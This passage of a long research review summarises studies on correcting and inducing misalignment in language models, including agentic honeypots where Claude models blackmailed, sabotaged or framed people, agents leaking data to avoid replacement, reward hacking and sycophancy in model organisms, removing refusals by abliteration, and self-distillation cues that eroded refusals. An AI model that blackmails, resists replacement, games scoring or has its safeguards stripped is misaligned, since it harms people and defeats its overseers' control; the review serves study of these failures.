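The final model sometimes ended its answers by repeating the same pleasantries. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions, from which the model had learned to repeat itself. Zhang concludes that the ability to self-improve emerges only in larger models, but an experiment with one model size can't establish that, and cleaning the revisions might have stopped the repetition.

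The drop to 42% is also weak evidence of self-correction, because GPT-4o did the judging and the paper gives no attack rate for the first stage alone. GPT-4o's choices were not always good, either. When a user asked about history's most effective bank robbers, it chose a refusal on the grounds that the question required too much research over an answer that explained why robbery should not be admired.

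Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested the critique and revision steps without training. They suppressed refusals in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by removing a single direction from the models' internal activations (*abliteration*). Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

The two Llama-based models improved most. One of them, which DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering, produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved little, mainly because they often failed to identify the harm in their own answers. Some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. When Llama 3.1 failed, it often identified the harm but left it in the answer with a warning.

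Chacón Menke and Tan suggest that model architecture explains the difference, but abliteration itself is another possible cause. It lowered Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, while the Llama-based models lost less than a point. Abliteration was meant to give Qwen a conduct flaw, but it also damaged the model's judgement. Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, but it could still pick out harmful situations in multiple-choice questions, so a different critique prompt might have worked better. Gemma lost only two points on the moral test, so damaged judgement does not fully explain its failure.

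### A flaw in Claude's conduct as an agent

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic corrected a flaw in its own models. In tests published in 2025, which used fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models and their competitors sometimes seriously misbehaved when acting as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In one test, an AI reading a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Two other tests gave the AI a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Tests like these, which tempt a model to misbehave, are called *honeypots*. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across these three.

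The researchers concluded that the main cause of such behaviour was a gap in training, though they also considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless conduct consisted of chat without tools. This training worked in conversation but did not carry over to agentic work, where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. In one honeypot, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

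Claude Sonnet 4 wrote much of the data that the researchers used to correct the flaw. They chose it over the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the same misbehaviour.

### Good actions and good reasons

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the honeypots, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted temptation. They later replaced the honeypot scenarios with conversations in which a user asks for advice.

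| Training data | Average misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Honeypot-like scenarios, answers filtered by a language model | 15% |
| The same scenarios, with an instruction added during sampling | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
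| Advice, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

The small improvement from filtering surprised Kutasov and colleagues, since every remaining transcript showed the right action in a situation much like the test. But if the model misbehaved in about a fifth of the training scenarios, filtering removed only that fifth of its answers, and the model then trained mostly on answers it already tended to give.

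Filtering with the reward model from Anthropic's ordinary training was even less effective. The researchers think this reward model, like Claude itself, was a poor guide to how an agent should behave in such situations.

Context distillation made a much larger difference. The best of several instructions told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people. The researchers deleted the instruction before training and again kept only answers in which the model resisted temptation. These answers contained more explicit moral reasoning than those written without the instruction. Without it, an agent that assessed damage to fishing boats refused to sabotage a rival system only after discussing at length how the rival threatened its goals. An agent given the instruction reasoned that changing performance data would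 be falsification and decided to object openly to the unfair metric.

When the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, they got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. They conclude that a model learns more from admirable reasons than from correct actions alone. The comparison supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the instruction could also have changed the tone, length and plans of the answers.

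They also tried a prompt telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Putting it before well-behaved answers during training lowered the misbehaviour rate further, as one would expect given the larger contrast between the two contexts.

### The difficult advice dataset

Training on near-copies of a test can fix the test result and little else. The researchers therefore built a dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. The pipeline has six steps:

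1. Divide Anthropic's constitution for Claude into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult and fairly serious problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and improve the message.
5. Have Claude answer with an instruction in view that encourages it to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite its answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

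In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks how much of the network an automated system should be able to shut down without human approval during a cyberattack. The current limit is 10%, set after an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new figure, explains why the operations staff and leadership should decide, and suggests faster ways to get approval.

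Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations produced the same result as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot-like scenarios, although none of the conversations involved an agent acting on its own. In the blackmail scenario, the trained model listed its options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the shutdown as the company's legitimate decision.

Step 6 accounted for most of this. Without it, the rate was 19%, even though step 5 had already sampled the answers under an instruction. On honeypot-like scenarios, the same kind of sampling alone had lowered the rate to 3%. The final rewrite may matter more when the training data look less like the test, though Kutasov and colleagues do not check this explanation. Skipping step 4 raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

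The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader, automated assessment, while the honeypot-like data brought no improvement. Anthropic's production models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypot-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But it misbehaved much more often in situations far from that training than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

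The pipeline for the advice data started with a description of the concern, a model willing to take extreme action in its own interests, and prompted Claude for relevant principles and scenarios. So although the form of the test was new to the model, the data targeted the failing that the test measures.

### Teaching the constitution through documents

If the model's behaviour as an agent comes from text about AIs in its pretraining data, further training on a different kind of text might change it. Anthropic tested this with *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which continues pretraining on documents written by a language model. The researchers then trained each model on a small, general set of chat transcripts so that it could act as an assistant.

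Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then divided these into several thousand subtypes and drafted documents for each. A new instance of Claude edited every draft. Some documents discussed the constitution directly, and some criticised it. Others were stories about AIs that behaved well, with narration explaining why the characters acted as they did. About 12,000 stories also depicted what the researchers call good mental health, such as staying calm in a difficult conversation.

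These experiments started from models that blackmailed in more than 60% of trials, so their results can't be compared with the 22% average above. More than 300 million tokens of mixed documents cut the blackmail rate to 25%. A version with more emphasis on positive stories cut it from 65% to 19%. Adding the stories about mental health reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone, although the stories were not about blackmail or anything like it. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

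They also converted the documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude replies with the same information. The documents taught the constitution's content better than the chats. The researchers suggest that models are accustomed to learning facts from documents, whereas the chats may teach the model that the assistant makes things up when asked about its values.

Models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that training did more than teach them to recite it. But the models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", even after training on high-quality examples. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.

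### Persistence and limits

Later training can undo a correction, so the researchers tested whether these gains lasted through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. All four had general training on chat and agentic tasks. Three were also trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those three received additional high-quality chat data. The researchers then trained all four versions with reinforcement learning for harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage throughout, and alignment continued to improve.

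This shows that good training can build on the correction, but leaves open whether the correction would survive training that rewards bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

In a separate experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the chat tasks used for reinforcement learning. The user's requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Performance on the honeypots still improved somewhat faster, which fits the explanation that earlier training had covered too narrow a range of situations.

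Anthropic has used these methods for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. The researchers warn that this result covers only the situations they tested and that they cannot rule out others in which Claude would take catastrophic action. Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and some results remain unexplained. Other developers may also find that the methods depend on details of Anthropic's training.

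### Model Spec Midtraining

The experiments with Claude combined documents and demonstrations but did not show exactly what each contributes. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. A *model spec* is another name for a constitution, and *midtraining* comes between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. The method first trains the model on synthetic documents about the spec, then on examples of the behaviour.

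In one example, researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about different specs. Both specs contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one attributed them to a taste for affordable things and the other to a fondness for American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on identical chats that expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other favoured pro-American positions in politics.

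Bayes' rule shows why the documents can make this difference. If two values predict the chats equally well, the chats don't change their relative probability, so the model's earlier beliefs determine which one it favors. The chats still strengthened the value that the documents had suggested, since documents followed by chats had a stronger effect than documents alone.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on agents that learn they may be replaced and can prevent it by leaking company data or endangering an employee. Their spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The chat examples were single exchanges without tools.

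| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Chat examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then chat examples | 5% | 7% |

The middle row follows part of *deliberative alignment*, an earlier method that trains a model on reasoning about its spec. Models trained on the documents first needed 10 to 60 times fewer chat examples to reach the same misbehaviour rate. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misbehaviour with or without the documents, so the test could not distinguish the methods. As with the advice data, the spec directly addressed the failing being tested, so the results are better evidence of generalisation to new situations than to new kinds of misconduct.

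The researchers also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and a third added many detailed subrules to match the second in length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour and *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

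### Whether training reinforces voiced reasons

These results fit a broader hypothesis that rewarding an answer also strengthens the motives a model voices in it. Fiora proposes this in *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026), based on ideas from a writer known as Janus, to explain why Claude 3 Opus seemed unusually committed to doing good. In tests where it was told that training would make it comply with harmful requests, Claude 3 Opus often wrote of its distress at causing harm, even in reasoning it believed nobody would read. Rewarding an answer raises the probability of every token in it, including those that express such motives. Fiora writes that this process can amplify motives but cannot set their direction, and argues in *Load bearing sincerity on the motive reinforcement thesis* (2026) that it helps only when the stated reasons read as sincere. The coding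 experiment by Azarbal and colleagues supports part of the hypothesis, since training on honest solutions with suspect reasoning taught some models to cheat. But a commenter on that work pointed out that reinforcing visible reasoning may not reinforce the hidden computation that produced it, because training could find another way to produce the same words. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) adds that a kind model and a deceptively kind one can behave identically in training, so rewards for outcomes cannot separate them. Character training could also have produced both Claude 3 Opus's values and its habit of explaining them. In *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification*, Daniels (2026) used context distillation with 350 training samples to instill a list of virtues in GPT-4.1. The model then volunteered its motives in every private reasoning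 trace, and described a request for help with cheating on a test as "a moment of extreme moral gravity". According to Anthropic's *Claude Character*, Claude 3 was the first model to receive character training.

### What people supplied

All of these corrections relied on people as well as a model. In Constitutional AI, people wrote the 16 principles, 42,496 of the harmful prompts, the example critiques and revisions, and all the labels for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues chose the principles ad hoc, and they recommend that a wider group develop such principles in future, since a few short sentences determine so much of the result.

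Anthropic's later pipeline automated more of the writing but still relied on people for direction. People wrote the constitution and told Claude how to make its prompts more realistic, for instance by not having users introduce themselves by name. They chose Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude Opus 4 to write the data. They also compared seven benign instructions for the honeypot-like scenarios and identified the one with the best honeypot score. That choice brought outside information into the process, even though Claude wrote every answer in the training data.

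The tests were the most important human contribution. The Claude 4 family was the first that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and the assessment exposed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 could explain why blackmail was wrong and write good advice about similar dilemmas, but it did not identify its own failure when acting as an agent. Without the honeypot tests, nobody would have known which behaviour to correct or that the first filtered dataset had barely changed it.

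## Training in which the model's own agreement is the only signal

Anthropic's corrections used principles, instructions and tests that people had supplied. Some training methods work without them and instead treat the model's agreement with itself as the sign of a good answer. In the simplest form of *self-rewarding*, an answer's reward depends only on the probability the model already gives it. *Self-consistency* samples many answers and favours the most common conclusion. *Self-distillation* trains a model to match its own outputs, usually ones produced with different sampling settings or extra text in the prompt. Imitating unfiltered samples changes nothing on average, so each method has to alter the mix of answers the model trains on, but none ensures that the new mix is better.

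### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term *sharpening* for any process that moves a model towards the answers it is most certain of. Their main example sets the reward to log π(y|x). Putting this reward into the exact solution of the penalised objective gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales.

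Training on the model's own agreement adds no information, but it can still help, because a model may be unable to find its own most likely answer. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be intractable, since the model writes one token at a time. Suppose 60% of replies to the business plan open with praise and split evenly among three wordings, at 20% each, while the other 40% state the flaw in one fixed wording. *Greedy decoding*, which takes the likeliest token at each step, always opens with praise, even though the candid wording is twice as likely as any other. Squaring each reply's probability and rescaling the results to sum to 100% raises the candid wording to 57%, so greedy decoding then produces it.

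With the roles reversed, candour becomes less likely. If candid answers have 60% of the probability, split evenly among three wordings, and a single flattering answer has the other 40%, squaring the probabilities cuts candour's share to 43%, and squaring again cuts it to 16%. Majority voting would avoid this because it adds up the probabilities of all answers that reach the same conclusion. But it requires a way to tell when two answers agree, which is simple for numbers and much harder for advice.

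Huang and colleagues sampled up to 50 answers to each problem from several models and kept the most probable one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and it often beat greedy decoding. They then trained two models on answers chosen this way. At its best checkpoint, Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, had relative gains over its own greedy decoding of 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic problems and 2% on school mathematics. Choosing the most probable answer hurt performance when the model was weak at the task, or when the most probable answers were short and skipped the reasoning.

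Agreement is a useful signal in mathematics because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model gets the right number 30% of the time and its other answers are spread over many wrong numbers, a vote picks the right one. A misaligned model's bad answers may be mostly alike. A model that flatters most users gives them much the same praise, so both the vote and the probabilities favour flattery.

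### What the self-rewarding theorem covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang et al., 2026) analyses a loop that repeats this process. In each round, the current model supplies the answers, the reward log π and the reference for the KL penalty.

Suppose a model gives a good answer with probability 40% and a bad one with probability 60%. With β = 1 and exact training, each round squares the two probabilities and rescales them. The good answer falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 30.8%, after one round, 16.5% after two, and 3.8% after three. If the good answer had started at 60%, it would have risen to 96% in three rounds. The log-odds double each round because a more lopsided policy produces a wider reward gap, whereas a fixed reward would add the same amount to the log-odds every round.

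Fu and colleagues track the loop with a *condition number*

κ = E[1 / π(y*(x)|x)], averaged over prompts x

where y*(x) is the model's own most likely answer. This is the coverage measure C from earlier, with the model's favourite answer in place of the best one. In the example, κ goes from 1.67 to 1.44, 1.20 and 1.04. The lowest possible value is 1, so by this measure the model improves while the good answer disappears.

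Their first theorem limits what one round can do. It counts a prompt as a failure if the trained model still gives its favourite answer a probability of at most one half. In hard cases, the share of failures after one round with n samples is at least of order

√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n)

where κ₀ is the starting model's condition number and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose between. A model with scattered probabilities therefore needs a very large sample. If the favourite answer has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 50%, κ₀ already exceeds a million.

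The main theorem covers T rounds. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of order

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its most likely and second most likely answers. Only the second term in the brackets depends on κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3.

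Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model, and they suggest that it guards against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem does not support the second claim, because it concerns only how confident the final model is in its most probable answer, whatever that answer is. Exact training with this reward makes the model more confident but never changes the order of the probabilities, so the most probable answer stays the same. The theorem also assumes a β of roughly 1/√n or less. With 10,000 samples, that raises the probabilities to about the 101st power, and a single exact round would leave the 40% answer with a probability far below one in a trillion.

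Even the claim about confidence is weaker than it looks, because removing the fading term completely can at most halve the bound. Since c covers every round, including the first, κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, so the fading term starts no larger than the term beside it.

Self-rewarding systems usually have the model grade its answers against a written rubric, a setup the theorem does not cover. The model can grade an answer it rarely produces above its usual ones, so a model with a conduct flaw could still correct itself this way.

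### Seven methods on deliberately flawed models

*Consistency training* is a broader name for methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself across samples, prompts or answer formats. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They fine-tuned seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 model organisms, each with one of four flaws:

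- **Reward hacking**, or exploiting faults in how a task is scored, for instance by writing code that only passes the known tests.
- **Emergent misalignment**, produced with risky financial advice.
- **Sycophancy**, produced with about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user proposed the right answer and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too.
- **A spurious correlation**, in which the model rated a restaurant review as positive because it mentioned the ambiance.

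In five of the methods, the flawed model generates new answers to held-out prompts and then trains on them. *Self-confidence* samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. *Diverse decoding* produces three answers with different search procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model ranks highest. *Multi-view consistency* asks for a direct answer, a step-by-step answer and a structured one, and keeps the direct answer if GPT-4o mini finds that it agrees with at least one of the others. In *self-refinement*, the model writes a draft, improves it, and trains on the improved version. In the *self-rewarding* version tested here, the model grades its answer from 0 to 5 and trains on the answer with the grade written in front.

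The remaining two methods use pairs of prompts, one neutral and one with added text that invites the flaw, such as a user's wrong guess. *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) trains the model to respond to the second prompt as it responds to the first. *Activation consistency training* (ACT) trains the model's internal activations on the second prompt to match those on the first.

The table gives the average change in the rate of misaligned behaviour, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control in which the model imitates its own greedy answers, with no scoring or selection.

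| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate before training | 76.1% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 77.6% |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
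| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Greedy self-training | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Results varied widely between runs, so Africa and Mani also counted the runs in which each flaw became less common. Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. The spurious correlation fell in half of the runs, as it would by chance.

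The large reductions from BCT and ACT probably reflect damage to the models rather than correction, since a model that can no longer do a task can't cheat at it. After this training, the models scored 26% and 28% on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other methods scored about 52%. Damage may also explain part of the rise in sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute that rise to models that were already sycophantic on neutral prompts, but the neutral prompt in their example just asks for a calculation and offers no opinion to agree with.

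The results also differed between models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed in the version that Meta had already trained as an assistant. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. The larger models had only one run per setting, but the reversal means that a test on a small model may wrongly predict whether a behavior will increase or decrease in a large one.

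### Selection or relabelling

Africa and Mani prove a proposition about methods that draw k answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as s increases, the misalignment rate of the selected answers stays the same or rises as k grows. If η never rises, the rate stays the same or falls. The proof needs only the fact that the highest of k scores tends to increase with k.

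When the model gives a good answer 40% of the time and k = 3, the selected answer is good 6.4% of the time if every bad answer outscores every good one, because all three samples must then be good. The rate is 78.4% if every good answer outscores every bad one, and it stays at 40% if the scores are unrelated to quality.

The measured curves were mostly close to the last case. The rate of misalignment usually varied by less than ten points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tenths of the answers. Selecting from more candidates did not help either. In one model, self-confidence, diverse decoding and self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 17.1%, 14.6% and 22.0% with a single candidate, which involves no selection, but by only 9.8%, 9.8% and 7.3% with 16 candidates.

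Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from relabelling, which means training the model on new answers whose distribution differs from its own. The greedy control supports this, since it reduced reward hacking more than three of the five answer-generating methods did. This result is consistent with the rule that plain imitation has no average effect, because greedy decoding replaces the model's usual spread of answers with one per prompt, which is a rough form of sharpening.

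Their explanation for sycophancy is less convincing. They argue that scoring and selection cause the increase, because greedy self-training left sycophancy almost unchanged. But among the methods that generate new answers, the two with the largest increases, self-refinement and self-rewarding, do not choose between candidates. Both put extra text around the answer, which is a request to improve a draft in self-refinement and a grade in self-rewarding. Diverse decoding, which does choose between candidates, slightly reduced sycophancy. The extra text is at least as plausible a cause.

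They also suggest that consistency training weakens brittle behaviour and strengthens coherent behaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of praise, while reward hacks took many forms. This fits the earlier example, in which sharpening favoured whichever answer had the most concentrated wording. However, they measured this only indirectly, by comparing the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model with those of a 70-billion-parameter one, which differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. They did not test how stable either flaw is within one model.

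Sycophancy still increased in 18 of 20 runs even when an independent reward model chose the answers, although only by 1.5 points on average. General safety also got worse. On StrongREJECT, a test on which higher scores mean fuller help with harmful requests, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the paper's appendices wrongly describes this rise as an improvement.

### Cutting off rare tokens

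In a 2026 course project at Stanford University, two students tested whether *simple self-distillation*, a method introduced to improve code generation, could reverse emergent misalignment. They added a small set of extra weights to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained them on bad medical advice. They then had the model answer 1,024 prompts from the same dataset and trained it on its own unfiltered answers, repeating this for ten rounds.

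Only the sampling settings could introduce a correction. A temperature of 1.6 flattened the token probabilities, but *truncation* limited each choice to at most 20 tokens and dropped those outside the most likely 80% of the probability. If an acceptable token has a probability of 95% and a bad one has 5%, truncation keeps the bad token out of the training data, but it removes the acceptable token if the probabilities are reversed.

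After ten rounds, the share of misaligned answers fell from 17.5% to 13.5%. In a second experiment, which trained a larger set of extra weights, the share fell from 10.2% to 5.8% for a mildly misaligned model but rose from 15.2% to 19.0% when the students had made the original flaw five times as strong. Multiplying the learned correction by 20 cut the mildly misaligned model's share to 0.5%.

The students attribute the difference to where the bad tokens fall in the probability distribution. They asked each model to name historical guests for a dinner party. In the mild version, the first names or surnames of dictators on their list had a combined probability of 0.23% as the next token, compared with 35.5% for respectable guests. In the severe version, the figures were 1.58% and 12.2%, so truncation would remove fewer dictators. Rare tokens could account for many bad answers. If a token that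 derails the answer has a probability of 0.05% at each of 200 positions, it will appear in about 10% of answers.

This was a small study. Each measurement used 400 answers to eight questions, every training condition ran once, and a single model judged the results. The fall from 17.5% to 13.5% is a change from 70 bad answers to 54, or about 1.6 standard errors. The increase in the severe version is no clearer. The study is an interesting demonstration that unfiltered self-training can help, but it doesn't establish at what point the training becomes harmful.

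### Safe models that learned to comply

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports the opposite experiment, which starts with models that behave well. The researchers used two 14-billion-parameter models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and 20 harmful requests that both models initially refused or answered safely. They added a harmless cue to the prompt, such as the word "Excellent", and trained each model to respond without the cue the way it responded with the cue.

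In this form of context distillation, the updated model replaces the starting model as the teacher after every step and is given the cue again. In the variant called off-policy, the model writes an answer with the cue in view, and training reduces the same KL divergence as in ordinary context distillation. In the on-policy variant, the model writes the answer without the cue, and the two distributions in the KL divergence swap places.

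Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that did not include the training prompts. Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. Phi-4 reached this level after four passes through the 20 training prompts (80 single-prompt updates), and Qwen3 after six (120 updates). "I like Owls" also raised Phi-4's compliance, to 89%. On-policy training with "Excellent" had a smaller effect, with compliance between 47% and 57%. The control cue, "Do not help with my request", produced no such increase.

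The model's scores on school mathematics and following instructions did not fall, so a developer who checked only those would have seen nothing wrong.

Three controls show that the damage required a teacher that changed along with the student. When the researchers trained the models on the initial cued answers in the ordinary way, compliance fell slightly. When they kept the starting model as a frozen teacher, compliance did not rise. Before any training, putting the harmless cues in the prompt left compliance unchanged or lowered it.

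A moving teacher can have a much larger effect than a frozen one. Suppose the cue multiplies the odds of a cheerful opening by 1.5, and 1% of answers begin cheerfully. With a frozen teacher, complete training raises this share to 1.5% and no further. With a moving teacher, it reaches 37% after ten complete rounds and 97% after twenty. The early answers could still be refusals, but a model that opens as if it were about to help may go on to do so.

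Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a similar explanation. They found that the trained model diverged from the original mainly in the first few tokens of its answers, where much of a language model's safety training is known to take effect. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and it does not yet predict which cues are dangerous.

Another experiment replaced the fixed cue with feedback from a simulated user. The user was told to accept refusals and give only general praise, and it began by praising the model's firmness. Compliance in Qwen3 still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. But the user had to respond positively to anything, so once the model began to comply, the user praised that too.

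Random harmless prompts did not cause the effect on their own. Harmless prompts caused it only when they were selected because their updates would favour harmful answers. Off-policy training on these prompts raised compliance to 83% in Qwen3 and 70% in Phi-4. The selection relied on answers from a model that had already been misaligned, so it added outside information about what harmful behaviour looks like. Off-policy training also raised compliance, to 72% in Qwen3 and 90% in Phi-4, when only 5 of the 20 prompts were harmful.

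The increase in compliance grew with model size across the Qwen3 family. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 points in the largest (32 billion). Larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, which would widen the gap between cued and uncued answers.

The headline figures are close to a worst case because, for each setting, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest compliance on a validation set, excluding models whose output had become nonsense. A few of the starting answers were also less safe than the paper implies. For example, when asked for an improvised weapon, Phi-4 said it could not assist, then discussed household objects as defensive tools. Neither issue explains a rise of more than 60 points.

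### Collapse

If recursive self-distillation continues for long enough, the output breaks down and the model repeats one phrase or echoes the cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded any checkpoint at which more than 5% of answers were unusable in this way. In their experiments, harmful compliance peaked before the output broke down, so broken output is not a reliable early warning of harmful compliance.

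Researchers also use *collapse* to mean a loss of variety, which can happen while every answer still reads well. Finite samples cause it by chance, as in the two-outcome model of Suresh and colleagues, and sharpening is designed to cause it. Fu and colleagues say their loop protects against collapse because κ stays under control, but κ = 1 means that the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. That is useful for arithmetic, but for a misaligned model, the discarded answers may include the good behaviour that a later judge would need to find.

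### What decides the direction

In all of these loops, training moves the model's distribution of answers towards that of the data it trains on. Sharpening shifts probability to the most likely wording, truncation removes rare tokens, and a cue shifts probability to the answers it makes more likely. These changes improve the model's values only where they happen to favour good behaviour, which is why the same kind of method can help with mathematics, weaken one flaw and strengthen another.

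Sharpening alone does not account for all the results. It should make a model's most common behaviour more common, yet reward hacking fell from a starting rate of 76%, and models that mostly refused harmful requests came to accept nearly all of them. Reward hacking may have fallen because the hacks were varied, or because the flaw was recent and shallow enough for almost any further training to remove it. The refusals disappeared only when a cue and a moving teacher were both present. Without the moving teacher, training on refusals preserved them, which is consistent with sharpening.

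Repetition also had opposite effects. Ten rounds of simple self-distillation seemed to improve a mildly misaligned model, while recursive self-distillation ruined safe ones. In both cases, the updated model supplied the next round's answers. However, simple self-distillation added nothing to the prompt, and its truncation kept removing rare tokens. In recursive self-distillation, the cue could push an updated model in a direction in which it had not pushed the original.

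That possibility weakens a check that works for ordinary context distillation, which is to compare answers with and without the added text before training. "Excellent" would have passed this check because it did not increase compliance at first. If the teacher changes during training, the developer would have to keep repeating the comparison and also test the model without the cue for harmful compliance. Freezing the teacher is safer, but it limits the gain to what the added text can achieve once.

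## Traits that survive filtering of the data

Many of the corrections described so far discard a model's bad answers and train on the rest. The remaining data is safe only if the flaw lies entirely in the discarded answers. Since 2025, researchers have found many cases in which it does not, although nearly all involve one model learning from another.

### Owls in number sequences

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named *subliminal learning*, in a paper later published in *Nature* as "Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data". They gave a *teacher* model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then trained a *student*, a copy of the same model without the instruction, to imitate the rest. When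 asked for a favourite animal, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

Teachers with emergent misalignment also passed it on through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes the transferred misalignment as statistically significant but modest and diffuse.

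Two controls narrowed down the cause. Shuffling the numbers across all the replies, which kept every number but destroyed their order, sharply reduced the effect. Students that started from weights different from the teacher's did not acquire the trait.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why shared weights matter. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small step Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

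η JᵀJΔ

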